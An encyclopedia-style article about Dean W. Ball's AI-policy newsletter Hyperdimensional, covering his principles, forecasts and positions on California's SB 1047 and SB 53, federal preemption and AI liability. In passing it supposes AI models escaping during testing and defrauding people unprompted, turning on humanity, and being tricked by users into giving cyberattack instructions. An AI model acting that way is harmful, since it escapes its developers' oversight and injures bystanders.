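# Hyperdimensional: Dean W. Ball's newsletter on AI policy

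## The newsletter, its author and the beliefs behind it

Hyperdimensional is a free newsletter about artificial intelligence and public policy that Dean W. Ball, an American policy analyst, has published on Substack since January 2024. Ball writes as a classical liberal, someone who thinks government should mainly provide security, the rule of law and property rights, and otherwise leave people free to act. Most issues are about what American governments should and should not do about AI. Ball wrote the newsletter while at several think tanks, before and after working in the White House in 2025, and has written it since July 2026 as an employee of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

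The newsletter usually covers the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier AI, and the few companies that build them. Those companies mostly keep their models on their own servers. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), so the developer cannot take the model back or monitor its use.

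In the United States, both the states and the federal government can regulate a technology. A state has a general power to pass laws for the health and safety of its residents. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but these include power over commerce between states, which easily covers software sold nationwide. A federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call federal preemption. Judges also make law through their decisions in individual cases. This common law includes most of the rules on tort liability, the duty to compensate someone for a wrongful injury. An injured person can therefore sue a company over harm from its AI even in a state that has never passed an AI statute.

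### Founding, growth and career

By the summer of 2023 Ball had decided to write about AI policy full time. He recalled in *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), an anniversary post, that the year's AI debate had alarmed him. He thought planning and regulation had already weakened America's ability to innovate in the physical world, and he feared that AI would become the pretext for doing the same in the digital world. He had spent a decade managing other people's research and had no formal background in policy writing. On 8 January 2024 he learned that he had not got what he called a dream job. Less than 24 hours later he sent the first issue of Hyperdimensional to 40 subscribers.

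By 19 December 2024 Ball had published 58 posts, at least one a week, and had well over 3,200 subscribers. The latest indication of his readership is a rough one from January 2026, when he wrote in *Measure Up (Re-posted)* (2026) that he had "something like half" his current number in late 2024. That would put the total at around 6,500. Single essays can get far more likes than the average issue. On Ball's home page in March 2026, a piece about the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War had 757 likes, while the most popular earlier posts had 167.

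Ball kept up the pace for two years and then slowed down. His post list has twelve entries for the fourteen weeks up to 12 February 2026. When he announced the OpenAI job that June, in *That Untravell'd World*, he wrote that he was already down to two or three posts a month and planned to continue the newsletter at that rate. A long essay from after the move, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), appeared on OpenAI's website in November with a note that the views were his own.

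Ball has spent most of his career at think tanks. According to his *Biography*, he earned a history degree from Hamilton College in 2014, worked at the Manhattan Institute until 2020, and then ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation. He was managing a program on state and local policy at Stanford's Hoover Institution when he started the newsletter, and then became a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In 2025 he spent five months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, and on 6 July 2026 he joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures.

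### The declared principles

The short statement of belief on Hyperdimensional's About page repeats word for word a passage from the launch post of January 2024. Ball has not changed the statement, though his views on particular laws have shifted. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and backed its successor, SB 53, in 2025.

Ball starts from the view that government's main functions are to keep citizens secure, uphold the rule of law and protect property rights. He adds that he does see a role for government but is skeptical of an expansive one in the economy. Taken alone, this view rules out fairly little, since a law against AI-assisted bioweapons, for example, is clearly a security measure. Ball accepts this point, and told Rob Wiblin in an interview on 24 September 2025 that catastrophic risks are the ones government is best placed to address.

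Ball also doubts that the state can ensure that the spread of AI is wholly "beneficial", because he thinks that neither the state nor anyone else knows what the word means in practice here. He concludes that society has to find out collectively, over a long time, and that its answers will be imperfect but will not be "an imposition from the top".

Finally, Ball believes that technological progress is the only thing that has durably improved material well-being, and that because everything decays, people need more of it even to maintain their current living standards. If the second, stronger claim is right, a pause on technology would leave people worse off even if they have no wish to be richer. But the claim is about technology in general, and doesn't show that a particular rule on a particular product would slow progress enough to matter.

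Ball's case against early regulation rests mainly on this premise about knowledge. If nobody can say what a good outcome looks like, lawmakers who write a statute now are guessing, and Ball thinks that guesses in law tend to stick. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said in the same interview, for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. His example was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills while in use. Engineers might achieve it by letting a model process an enormous amount of text at once, which would hardly change the governance problem. Or they might find a way for the model to update its own parameters as it goes, which would bring a different set of risks. Ball does not want a legal regime that assumes either method.

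Ball made a more philosophical version of the argument in a Hyperdimensional post later in 2024. Engineers needed neural networks because nobody could write down the rules of things like language or protein folding. For the same reason, he argued, nobody should expect to write good rules for AI from scratch. He preferred to apply existing law, norms and precedent, and to regulate physical bottlenecks, such as the machines that synthesize DNA, rather than the models that might help someone design a virus.

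A critic would reply that people can know what is bad without knowing what is good. A legislature with no theory of wholly beneficial AI can still be confident that it does not want chatbots coaching people on how to make a pathogen. Ball partly agrees. He favors acting early against well-defined threats, such as the danger quantum computers pose to current encryption, and he puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class. He and the critic would still disagree about how many AI risks are that well defined.

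The critic would also deny that holding off on laws keeps the question open. Companies make choices that stick too, and Ball is worried about exactly this: an OpenAI worth $50 trillion, he told Wiblin, would be "a really big problem for us". He said that fear of concentrated power was part of why he entered the field, as a defender of open-weight models, which spread the ability to build AI more widely. In public he had mostly talked about innovation, because that argument made sense to people at the time. (He then allowed that open models might turn out to be terrible.)

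Wiblin pressed Ball on timing, suggesting that rules may come too late if governments wait for a risk to become clear, and that in a field changing this fast it may never become clear. Early rules would at least give everyone practice and could be revised. Ball answered that democratic governments properly react to what the public wants, and that laws affecting millions of people require more confidence than he has. He might be 60 or 70 percent sure of his picture of the future, which is enough to bet on in financial markets but not enough to impose on others. He also expects advanced AI to change government itself, so he sees little sense in stretching today's aging institutions to cover it. This fairly answers the charge that he ignores his own forecasts, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about acting too late. A high bar for legislation makes sense if the effects of mistaken laws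 last longer than those of mistaken delays, but a delay that allows a catastrophe can't be reversed.

### Forecasts

Ball holds these views while expecting AI to be a major technology. In 2024 he expected that within a decade or so AI systems would be able to automate most of the productive work people do on computers. In the September 2025 interview he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%", and thought it would likely arrive in five to ten. By superintelligence he meant a system robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains. He also predicted that AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, without a new kind of architecture.

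Ball doubts that a machine could become godlike, so clever that it could design working nanotechnology by thought alone. In the 2024 post, he argued that people build knowledge through feedback from the world, so thought alone runs into limits, however fast it is. In 2025 he added that physical equipment is replaced slowly. The United States has nuclear submarines that it does not plan to retire until the 2050s, so a takeover that depends on wiring AI into everything cannot happen overnight. He considered the odds of a model turning on humanity low but not zero. He argued that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so an AI that wanted power would do better by creating economic value.

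Ball takes little comfort from that last argument. He can imagine a future in which GDP is far higher and AI does nearly all the cognitive work, but a few people collect rents from whatever chokepoints they own and everyone else gets by in something like a gift economy of care and religious practice. He pointed to the view, which historians dispute, that the agricultural revolution left ordinary people worse fed and less healthy for a very long time.

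### Recursive self-improvement

In the same interview Ball was cautious about how soon AI could take over AI research. He expected models to run experiments well before they could pursue a big idea for months, and he thought scarce computing power and diminishing returns would slow progress. He sounded more urgent five months later in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published on 5 February 2026, which opens with the claim that the frontier companies have begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. Within a year or two, Ball wrote, their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them software. He asked readers to assume that substantial automation was near and devoted the essay to its consequences.

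The argument for modest effects is that returns diminish. In Ball's explanation of the "scaling laws" that relate computing power to performance, ten times more computing power raises a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and another tenfold increase raises it only to 99.9%. The argument for large effects is that researchers also find ways to get more from the same hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts those gains at about 400% a year for a single company, which Ball interprets as a model four times better for the same computing power.

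To see what automation might add, Ball imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, 800 of them hunting for small gains within current methods and 200 looking for new methods. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, having ten times as many would turn gains of 400% a year into 4,000%. Ball finds this unlikely, since the humans may already have been finding most of the available gains. Automation might double the rate to 800%, raise it by a fifth to 480%, or only speed up the discovery of gains that people would have found anyway. The effect on the other 200 researchers' work depends on how many new directions are left, and on whether pursuing them takes real-world data that software cannot collect. The figures are illustrations with no measurement behind them, and the actual effect depends on how many gains are still undiscovered, which nobody knows. Even so, with much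 larger data centers about to open, Ball called faster progress in 2026 than in any previous year "probably the conservative forecast".

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* followed a week later. Ball now wrote that, at the low end, noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the high end, superintelligence would follow within a few months to two years of automated research beginning in earnest. He considered both realistic and something in between most likely. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that does expect an intelligence explosion, replied under the post that the high-end forecast depended heavily on the meaning of "in earnest". The group estimated that current systems sped up research by less than 50% overall and that the explosion would come only around full automation, probably some years off.

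Ball's policy advice is narrower than his forecasts might suggest. At the time, he opposed binding safety standards for frontier companies. He considered the matter important, but thought that officials could not yet design standards that would improve on current practice, and might well make it worse. He wanted instead to fill a gap in verification. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, but neither law provides a way to check that they do what they publish. Ball compared this to requiring Walmart to disclose its accounts in a world without auditors. His recent example was OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Within a day, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, and with no trusted body to settle the matter, people argued about it online.

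He proposed that private expert organizations, under federal oversight, test the companies' safety claims and report on them. Congress could set this up, or an insurer could require it as a condition of coverage. Ball warned that the costs could shut out new companies, that the industry could capture the organizations, and that the testing could become a box-checking exercise. He disclosed that he advised several groups in this field and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup.

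The proposal closely fits the About page. A verifier only has to check whether a company kept its promises, and doesn't need to know what "beneficial" means. This is also a weakness, because a company that promises little will pass easily.

Ball has since named a condition under which these principles would fail. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, the basis of the essay on OpenAI's website, he attacked the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace humans in running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), his main evidence was that joblessness is much lower than believers in that future would have predicted from what AI can already do. This is stronger evidence against their timing than against the outcome they predict. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and told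 the audience that if companies run by AI alone start to outcompete human ones, much of what liberalism rests on might "have to go out the window."

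## State AI laws and federal preemption

Ball's post *California's Effort to Strangle AI* brought Hyperdimensional its first sizable readership. It criticized SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced on 7 February 2024, a month after the newsletter began. The bill would have imposed safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Ball has followed state legislatures since. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What's Up With the States* (2025), he reported that they had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, mostly out of an urge "to do something about AI". Two months later he published a proposed federal statute that would preempt some of them.

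### SB 1047

The bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. Ball thought the compute threshold might be too high to cover even GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

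Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it enabled certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

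- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

The developer had to certify the determination and its basis under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the parameters from theft, be able to shut the model down, and follow guidance from several bodies, including a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Before release, it needed reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model or a modified version to cause one of the listed harms. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding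 labor, and up to 30% for later violations.

Ball argued that the similar-performance test would catch startups, because small open models kept matching older, much larger ones. He also doubted that anyone could rule out misuse of a general-purpose tool, especially before building it. To show why, he had GPT-4 write an email in which a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant asked employees to reset their passwords. The model could not have detected that this was phishing. He added that Apple could not guarantee that a MacBook would never cause substantial harm.

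The example is a weaker objection to the bill than it looks. The bill counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, and any fluent writer can produce that email without GPT-4. But Ball was right that a developer would have to guess before training whether a model would meet that test, when nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do.

Two of his claims went further than the bill's text. One was that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". The bill's definition of a covered model excluded models well below the frontier, and the bill set up a committee to consider tax credits for their developers. A developer could also release a covered model openly if it had made the safety determination, because the duty to prevent misuse applied only to models without one. The claim is much stronger for open models that didn't qualify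 for that determination. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't stop people from removing the safeguards, so the developer could hardly have met the conditions for releasing such a model.

Ball later narrowed this claim. In April, he warned in an email, published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, that developers might barely be able to release open models at "the current AI frontier". By August, he was referring instead to "the frontiers of the future".

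Ball also wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". He was mistaken about perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explained that a California court can convict someone of perjury only for willfully stating what they know to be false. Wiener also told critics, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." An honest developer might still have faced civil penalties, since the original text had no protection for good-faith errors. Wiener soon added one. Under the March version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024), a developer would count as compliant if it reported such an error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. In his April email, Ball still wrote that developers would sign a guarantee "with potential jail time on the line".

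Ball had warned readers in February that he was not a lawyer and might get legal nuances wrong. He returned to the bill in an August issue of Hyperdimensional and recommended the February post as background. He noted that many provisions had changed since, but did not correct either claim.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, discussed the substantial changes to the bill with Ball on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. The changes removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. They also required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from someone else's model.

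Ball had hoped for a workable compromise, but he kept three objections. First, he expected the regulator to lack expertise and to give in to groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. A Board of Frontier Models would still issue guidelines, which he thought would become rules in practice. Second, he said the bill required developers to comply with safety standards that did not exist. They had to take reasonable care that a model did not give "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, yet users could trick nearly every model of the day into giving them, depending on what a court considered precise. Third, he thought the liability would be too great for open models. Courts could treat a developer's safety plan as only one factor among many, and Ball feared they would hold open developers responsible for whatever others did with their models.

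Calvin had a good answer on liability. He said frontier developers already owe reasonable care under existing law, but nobody knows exactly what that requires. The bill would have clarified that it includes cybersecurity, testing and attention to how others might misuse a model. If he was right, much of Ball's objection was to existing law, and defeating the bill left developers with the same vague standard and less guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the *Guide to SB 1047* on the blog thezvi, concluded that the main thing the bill's late text added to current law was transparency.

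Supporters also argued that only the developer can help prevent the worst kinds of misuse. An account of the campaign on the blog Astral Codex Ten, based on anonymous supporters, gave the hypothetical example of al-Qaeda adapting one of Meta's open models for terrorism. A law that regulates the model's users would then depend on al-Qaeda complying with California regulations. Ball's point that the harms in the bill were already illegal does not answer this, because criminal law deters terrorists poorly.

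Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. It passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law limited to the largest models could give the public false confidence when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Ball's complaint was nearly the opposite. After the veto, he suggested that the safety movement break the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

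### SB 53 and the change of position

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took roughly that shape. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. An early version also called for annual outside audits, but the final law does not. A California Assembly analysis of that early version noted that developers would have to disclose their policy on shutting a model down but, unlike under SB 1047, would not have to maintain the ability to do so.

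The two bills differ most on liability. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. According to the California Assembly's summary, late amendments cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on computing power for training, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. Anthropic (2025) said it endorsed SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047, though it preferred federal rules.

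The bill was now much closer to what Ball wanted. Companies would write their own frameworks, no new board would issue safety guidelines, and open developers took on no new liability for other people's misuse. Ball's views had also changed since August 2024, when he wrote that policy should react to known facts and that the dangers behind SB 1047 did not describe "the world we live in today". He had promised then to update his views if new evidence appeared.

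Evidence of the risk began to appear in the month of the veto, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It was far better than earlier models at math and at writing software, a skill that also matters for cyberattacks. By October 2025 Ball thought there was enough real-world evidence that frontier systems could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and that the risk merited "modest policy action". He still expected prescriptive rules to cause more problems than they solved. He showed his support for SB 53's approach most clearly by putting its main duty into his own federal bill.

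Reasoning models also undermined SB 1047's use of training compute to decide which models to regulate. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written before Ball joined the White House. A threshold of 10^26 operations makes sense if the computing power used in training largely determines what a model can do. But o1 also improves when it has more time to think about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and math even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

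Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used to produce synthetic training data, for runs that failed and restarted, or for a model that keeps learning after its release. States could answer differently, so one state's law might cover a model that a nearly identical law in another state exempts. Companies could also arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

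Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to large developers, identified by something like annual spending on AI research. In the United States, that would cover five to ten firms. Financial and insurance regulation often works this way because risky products in those industries change quickly. Such rules can also cover matters largely unrelated to any particular model, such as how a company protects its secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by insiders. They leave open how strict the rules should be, so someone who wants much tougher regulation than Ball does could accept the argument. However, a spending threshold misses a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

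### Ball's federal proposal

Ball used this kind of threshold in *Be It Enacted*, his October 2025 post proposing federal preemption, and in the accompanying draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Under the draft, the largest developers accept permanent disclosure duties in exchange for a three-year pause, which Ball calls a learning period, on some state laws aimed at developers. The draft relies on the common law for compensation after harm.

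A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months must publish a safety and security framework. The framework sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when it finds them, and when it would stop training or deployment.

A separate duty applies to developers that average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and whose products minors might foreseeably use, as well as to anyone who makes a language model primarily for children. They must publish a model specification, a document describing how the model is meant to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict, with an annex on protections for minors. Ball kept the two thresholds separate because a company can meet one without meeting the other. Character.AI has many users for its companion chatbots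 but probably spends too little on research to be required to have a framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but has no product that would need a specification.

The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties under its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. The draft does not expressly require companies to follow a published framework, though the commission might use its ordinary powers against deception if a company broke its public promises.

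During the learning period, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The ban applies only to the extent that the obligation regulates how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States keep their general laws and can still regulate users and "deployers", who offer AI systems to others.

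A safety-disclosure law like SB 53 would fall under the third area, because the draft treats required disclosure of safety assessments as a disclosure mandate. Another state could not pass its own version, but it is less clear whether California could keep enforcing the original. Ball's post mentions only enacting laws. The draft also bars enforcing them, but only if their obligations are "new", and it gives no date after which an obligation counts as new. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they regulate the workplace. Its incident-reporting requirements might not, and the federal draft would only require each company to describe its own reporting commitments.

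The pause would clearly block states from requiring developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for instance by testing a model for bias against job applicants and retraining it. An employer that rejected people because of a biased model would still be liable under the state's civil rights law.

The draft may or may not preempt a state mental-health rule for chatbots. It lists compulsive use and self-harm among the harms it covers, so a state could not tell a developer how to train its model to respond to a suicidal user. However, a company that runs its own chatbot is both a developer and a deployer, and a rule that the app must display a crisis line's number seems to regulate deployment. That rule would probably stand on the text alone. But in the post, Ball describes a broader bar on any law that makes developers change their systems to serve customers in one state, and companies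 would surely argue for that reading in court.

A rule on therapists is an easier case because a therapist who consults a chatbot about a patient is a user. Ball himself says the state could therefore restrict or forbid the practice.

### Preemption in Congress

The Senate had already voted 99–1, on 1 July 2025, to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Ball's proposed pause was shorter, covered fewer subjects and came with federal duties, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would have received it. He wrote in October that his doubts about the politics of preemption had grown since he left government.

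The next serious attempt was closer to Ball's design. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The table compares Ball's text with the draft's terms as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| | Ball's draft, October 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
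|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with $1 billion of AI research spending in 36 months | Frontier developers with over $500 million of revenue in the previous year |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| State laws paused | New duties on developers in four subject areas | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of a model |
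| Length of pause | Three years | Three years |
| State laws on use and deployment | Preserved | Preserved |
| Enforcement | Federal Trade Commission | Up to $1 million a day; state attorneys general can enforce |

The congressional draft would pause laws on more subjects than Ball's, but it gives state officials a part in enforcement, which Ball's does not. State law may explain much of what the two have in common, so the resemblance does not prove that Ball influenced the congressional draft. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Ball had also built on California's.

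Critics objected most to the pause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the pause would turn the current floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". He argued that state lawmakers had been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws, and that state laws on child safety and consumer protection already did far more than this draft.

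Ball's own premises also support letting states legislate. If nobody yet knows which rules work, fifty legislatures can help find out by trying different ones, and lawmakers will learn less from a learning period that forbids those trials. Ball conceded in *Be It Enacted* that preemption suits fields where people agree on the right rules, and that they do not agree on AI. The best reply is that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up regulating the whole country, and the states would not be running separate experiments. This is a serious problem for rules about how to train a model, but much less of one for disclosure rules, because a company can usually write one document that satisfies several states.

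In July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The quoted phrase also appears in Ball's text. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

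As of December 2026 Congress has passed no law preempting state AI rules, but President Trump has tried other means. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a statute like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court has decided the question for Colorado's act, because the state replaced it in May with a weaker law while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

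Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. That would set a federal standard without the pause Ball wanted, since states could still add stricter duties for developers.

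## Who should pay when AI causes harm

Ball's draft statute left compensation to the common law. Six months earlier, he had proposed nearly the opposite, a plan that would protect frontier developers from many lawsuits if they met private safety standards.

Most suits over accidental injury are for negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and so caused the harm. Reasonable care is the care a sensible person would have taken in the same situation, and a jury often decides what that was. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a dog that slips through a well-built fence and damages a neighbor's car, leaving its owner liable despite the fence. A safe harbor protects defendants from liability if they meet stated conditions.

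### The liability series

Ball published this two-part series in February 2025, after deciding that almost everyone in the SB 1047 debate, himself included, was confused about liability. The first part recounts how Americans, for a long time, mostly settled responsibility for harm by contract, and how a court could dismiss a negligence claim if the victim had contributed to the accident at all. These rules worked badly for cars, drugs and electrical appliances, which large companies sold on take-it-or-leave-it terms.

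In the mid-twentieth century, a group of judges and scholars set out to make manufacturers pay for harm caused by their products, expecting them to respond by investing in safety and insurance. Courts broadened negligence and applied strict liability to products, sometimes overriding terms the buyer had agreed to.

Ball called the result a failure. Malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, towns canceled recreation programs because they could not afford insurance, and many companies stopped making vaccines. Lawyers had a reason to sue whoever was richest, and juries had to decide questions of cause and effect that divide experts. His opening example was a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, later cut to $21 million. Ball wrote that the World Health Organization and other authorities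 rated the chemical an unlikely carcinogen, but the organization's own cancer research agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

Ball conceded that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, so his judgment that it was a "failure" rests only on its costs. He also had to correct the essay to say that, since 1998, influential guidance for judges has assessed design defects by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, a test much closer to negligence. This matters for AI because every copy of a model is the same, so a harmful answer would usually count as a design flaw.

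The second part, published a week later, explains how software mostly escaped liability. Lawyers struggled to prove that something intangible had caused a physical injury, or to define reasonable care in programming. Software companies also disclaimed all liability in their license agreements, and courts upheld these disclaimers, though they had rejected similar ones for physical goods. But no statute protects software in general, so judges could change this without new legislation. A federal appeals court had already allowed a suit to proceed over a Snapchat feature that showed how fast the user was traveling.

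Ball thought that defending the status quo was the riskiest course for the industry, because the industry would have to keep winning in fifty legislatures and in the courts. As a compromise, the law could give a safe harbor to developers that obeyed a regulator or followed industry best practices. If the safe harbor depended on best practices, a startup with a better idea could ignore them and accept the risk of a lawsuit.

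For the long run, Ball was drawn to reviving the use of contracts to decide who pays for harm. A business that wanted to use an AI agent would have its own AI negotiate terms with the developer's, while other AI systems priced the risk. The developer might offer generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and participating developers would get protection from tort claims. Ball did not expect these contracts to deal with catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic.

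The main objection came from a reader in Hyperdimensional's comments, who pointed out that an injured bystander has signed no contract. If a careless developer's product hurts a bystander, someone has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the bystander is also a policy choice. The reader thought it was a bad one because the developer was at fault and could have prevented the harm more easily.

Ball replied that he wasn't sure they disagreed. He wrote that contracts can cover some harms to outsiders and tort law can cover the others, which he suspected were fairly rare. He complained that safety advocates were so absorbed in extreme cases that they ignored the risks businesses and insurers face today. He also doubted that the threat of negligence suits makes companies guard against catastrophe.

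The reader then turned to the safe harbor for best practices. A company can already tell a jury that it followed industry standards, and the jury can find those standards too lax. Under Ball's safe harbor, following the standards would end the case, even if the companies had written them themselves. This is a serious problem for the compromise even if bystander injuries are rare, because the people who are injured still need someone to sue.

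### Private governance

That spring Ball proposed giving the job of writing standards to independent bodies. He now considered tort liability one of the most severe risks to AI innovation, although a year earlier he would not have put it among the major ones. The scheme, which draws on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, works as follows:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
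2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security, and developers can opt in to whichever body they prefer.
3. The body certifies the developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. A certified developer gets a safe harbor from tort claims.
5. The developer forfeits the safe harbor if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body can also withdraw it for breaking the standards.
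6. The commission audits the bodies in turn. If it revokes a body's license, every developer that the body certified loses protection.

Ball published two versions, which differ on the fourth step. In Hyperdimensional, that step covers all tort claims in a state, but in the paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it covers only claims over customers' misuse of a model.

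The paper defends this narrower shield by comparing AI to the telephone. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because people can misuse phones in so many ways that the company would be liable for much of what goes wrong in society. Intelligence has even more uses. Liability for negligence depends partly on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball argues that almost any misuse of a human-level AI would be. But unlike a phone line, a model can write the fraudster's words, and its developer can train it to refuse.

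Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to write thousands of messages that seem to come from a bank, and a retiree who has never used the model loses $40,000. She can sue the fraudster, who has probably disappeared or spent the money. Under ordinary negligence law, she can also sue the developer, but she would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by ignoring a cheap and well-known way to detect mass impersonation, and that this failure caused her loss. Even then she might lose, because negligence law often doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial harm.

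Under either version of the safe harbor, the retiree must prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence to recover her loss. Ordinary carelessness is no longer enough. The versions differ when nobody has misused the model. If it escapes during the developer's own testing and defrauds her unprompted, she can bring an ordinary tort suit under the paper's version, but the newsletter's version still protects a developer that was merely careless.

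A reader raised a harder case, in which a certified startup's financial agent cheats elderly clients out of millions. Ball answered that much would depend on whether the startup ran the agent itself or sold it to other firms. He thought something so egregious would probably indicate malfeasance, in which case the startup would lose its protection. If there were no malfeasance, the clients could not recover their money from the startup in tort.

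### SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney took up the idea in SB 813, a 2025 California bill. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the attorney general would designate financially independent organizations for three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. Certified developers would get an affirmative defense against civil suits over harm from AI. A defendant normally has to raise and prove such a defense in court, so a certified developer could still have faced a lawsuit.

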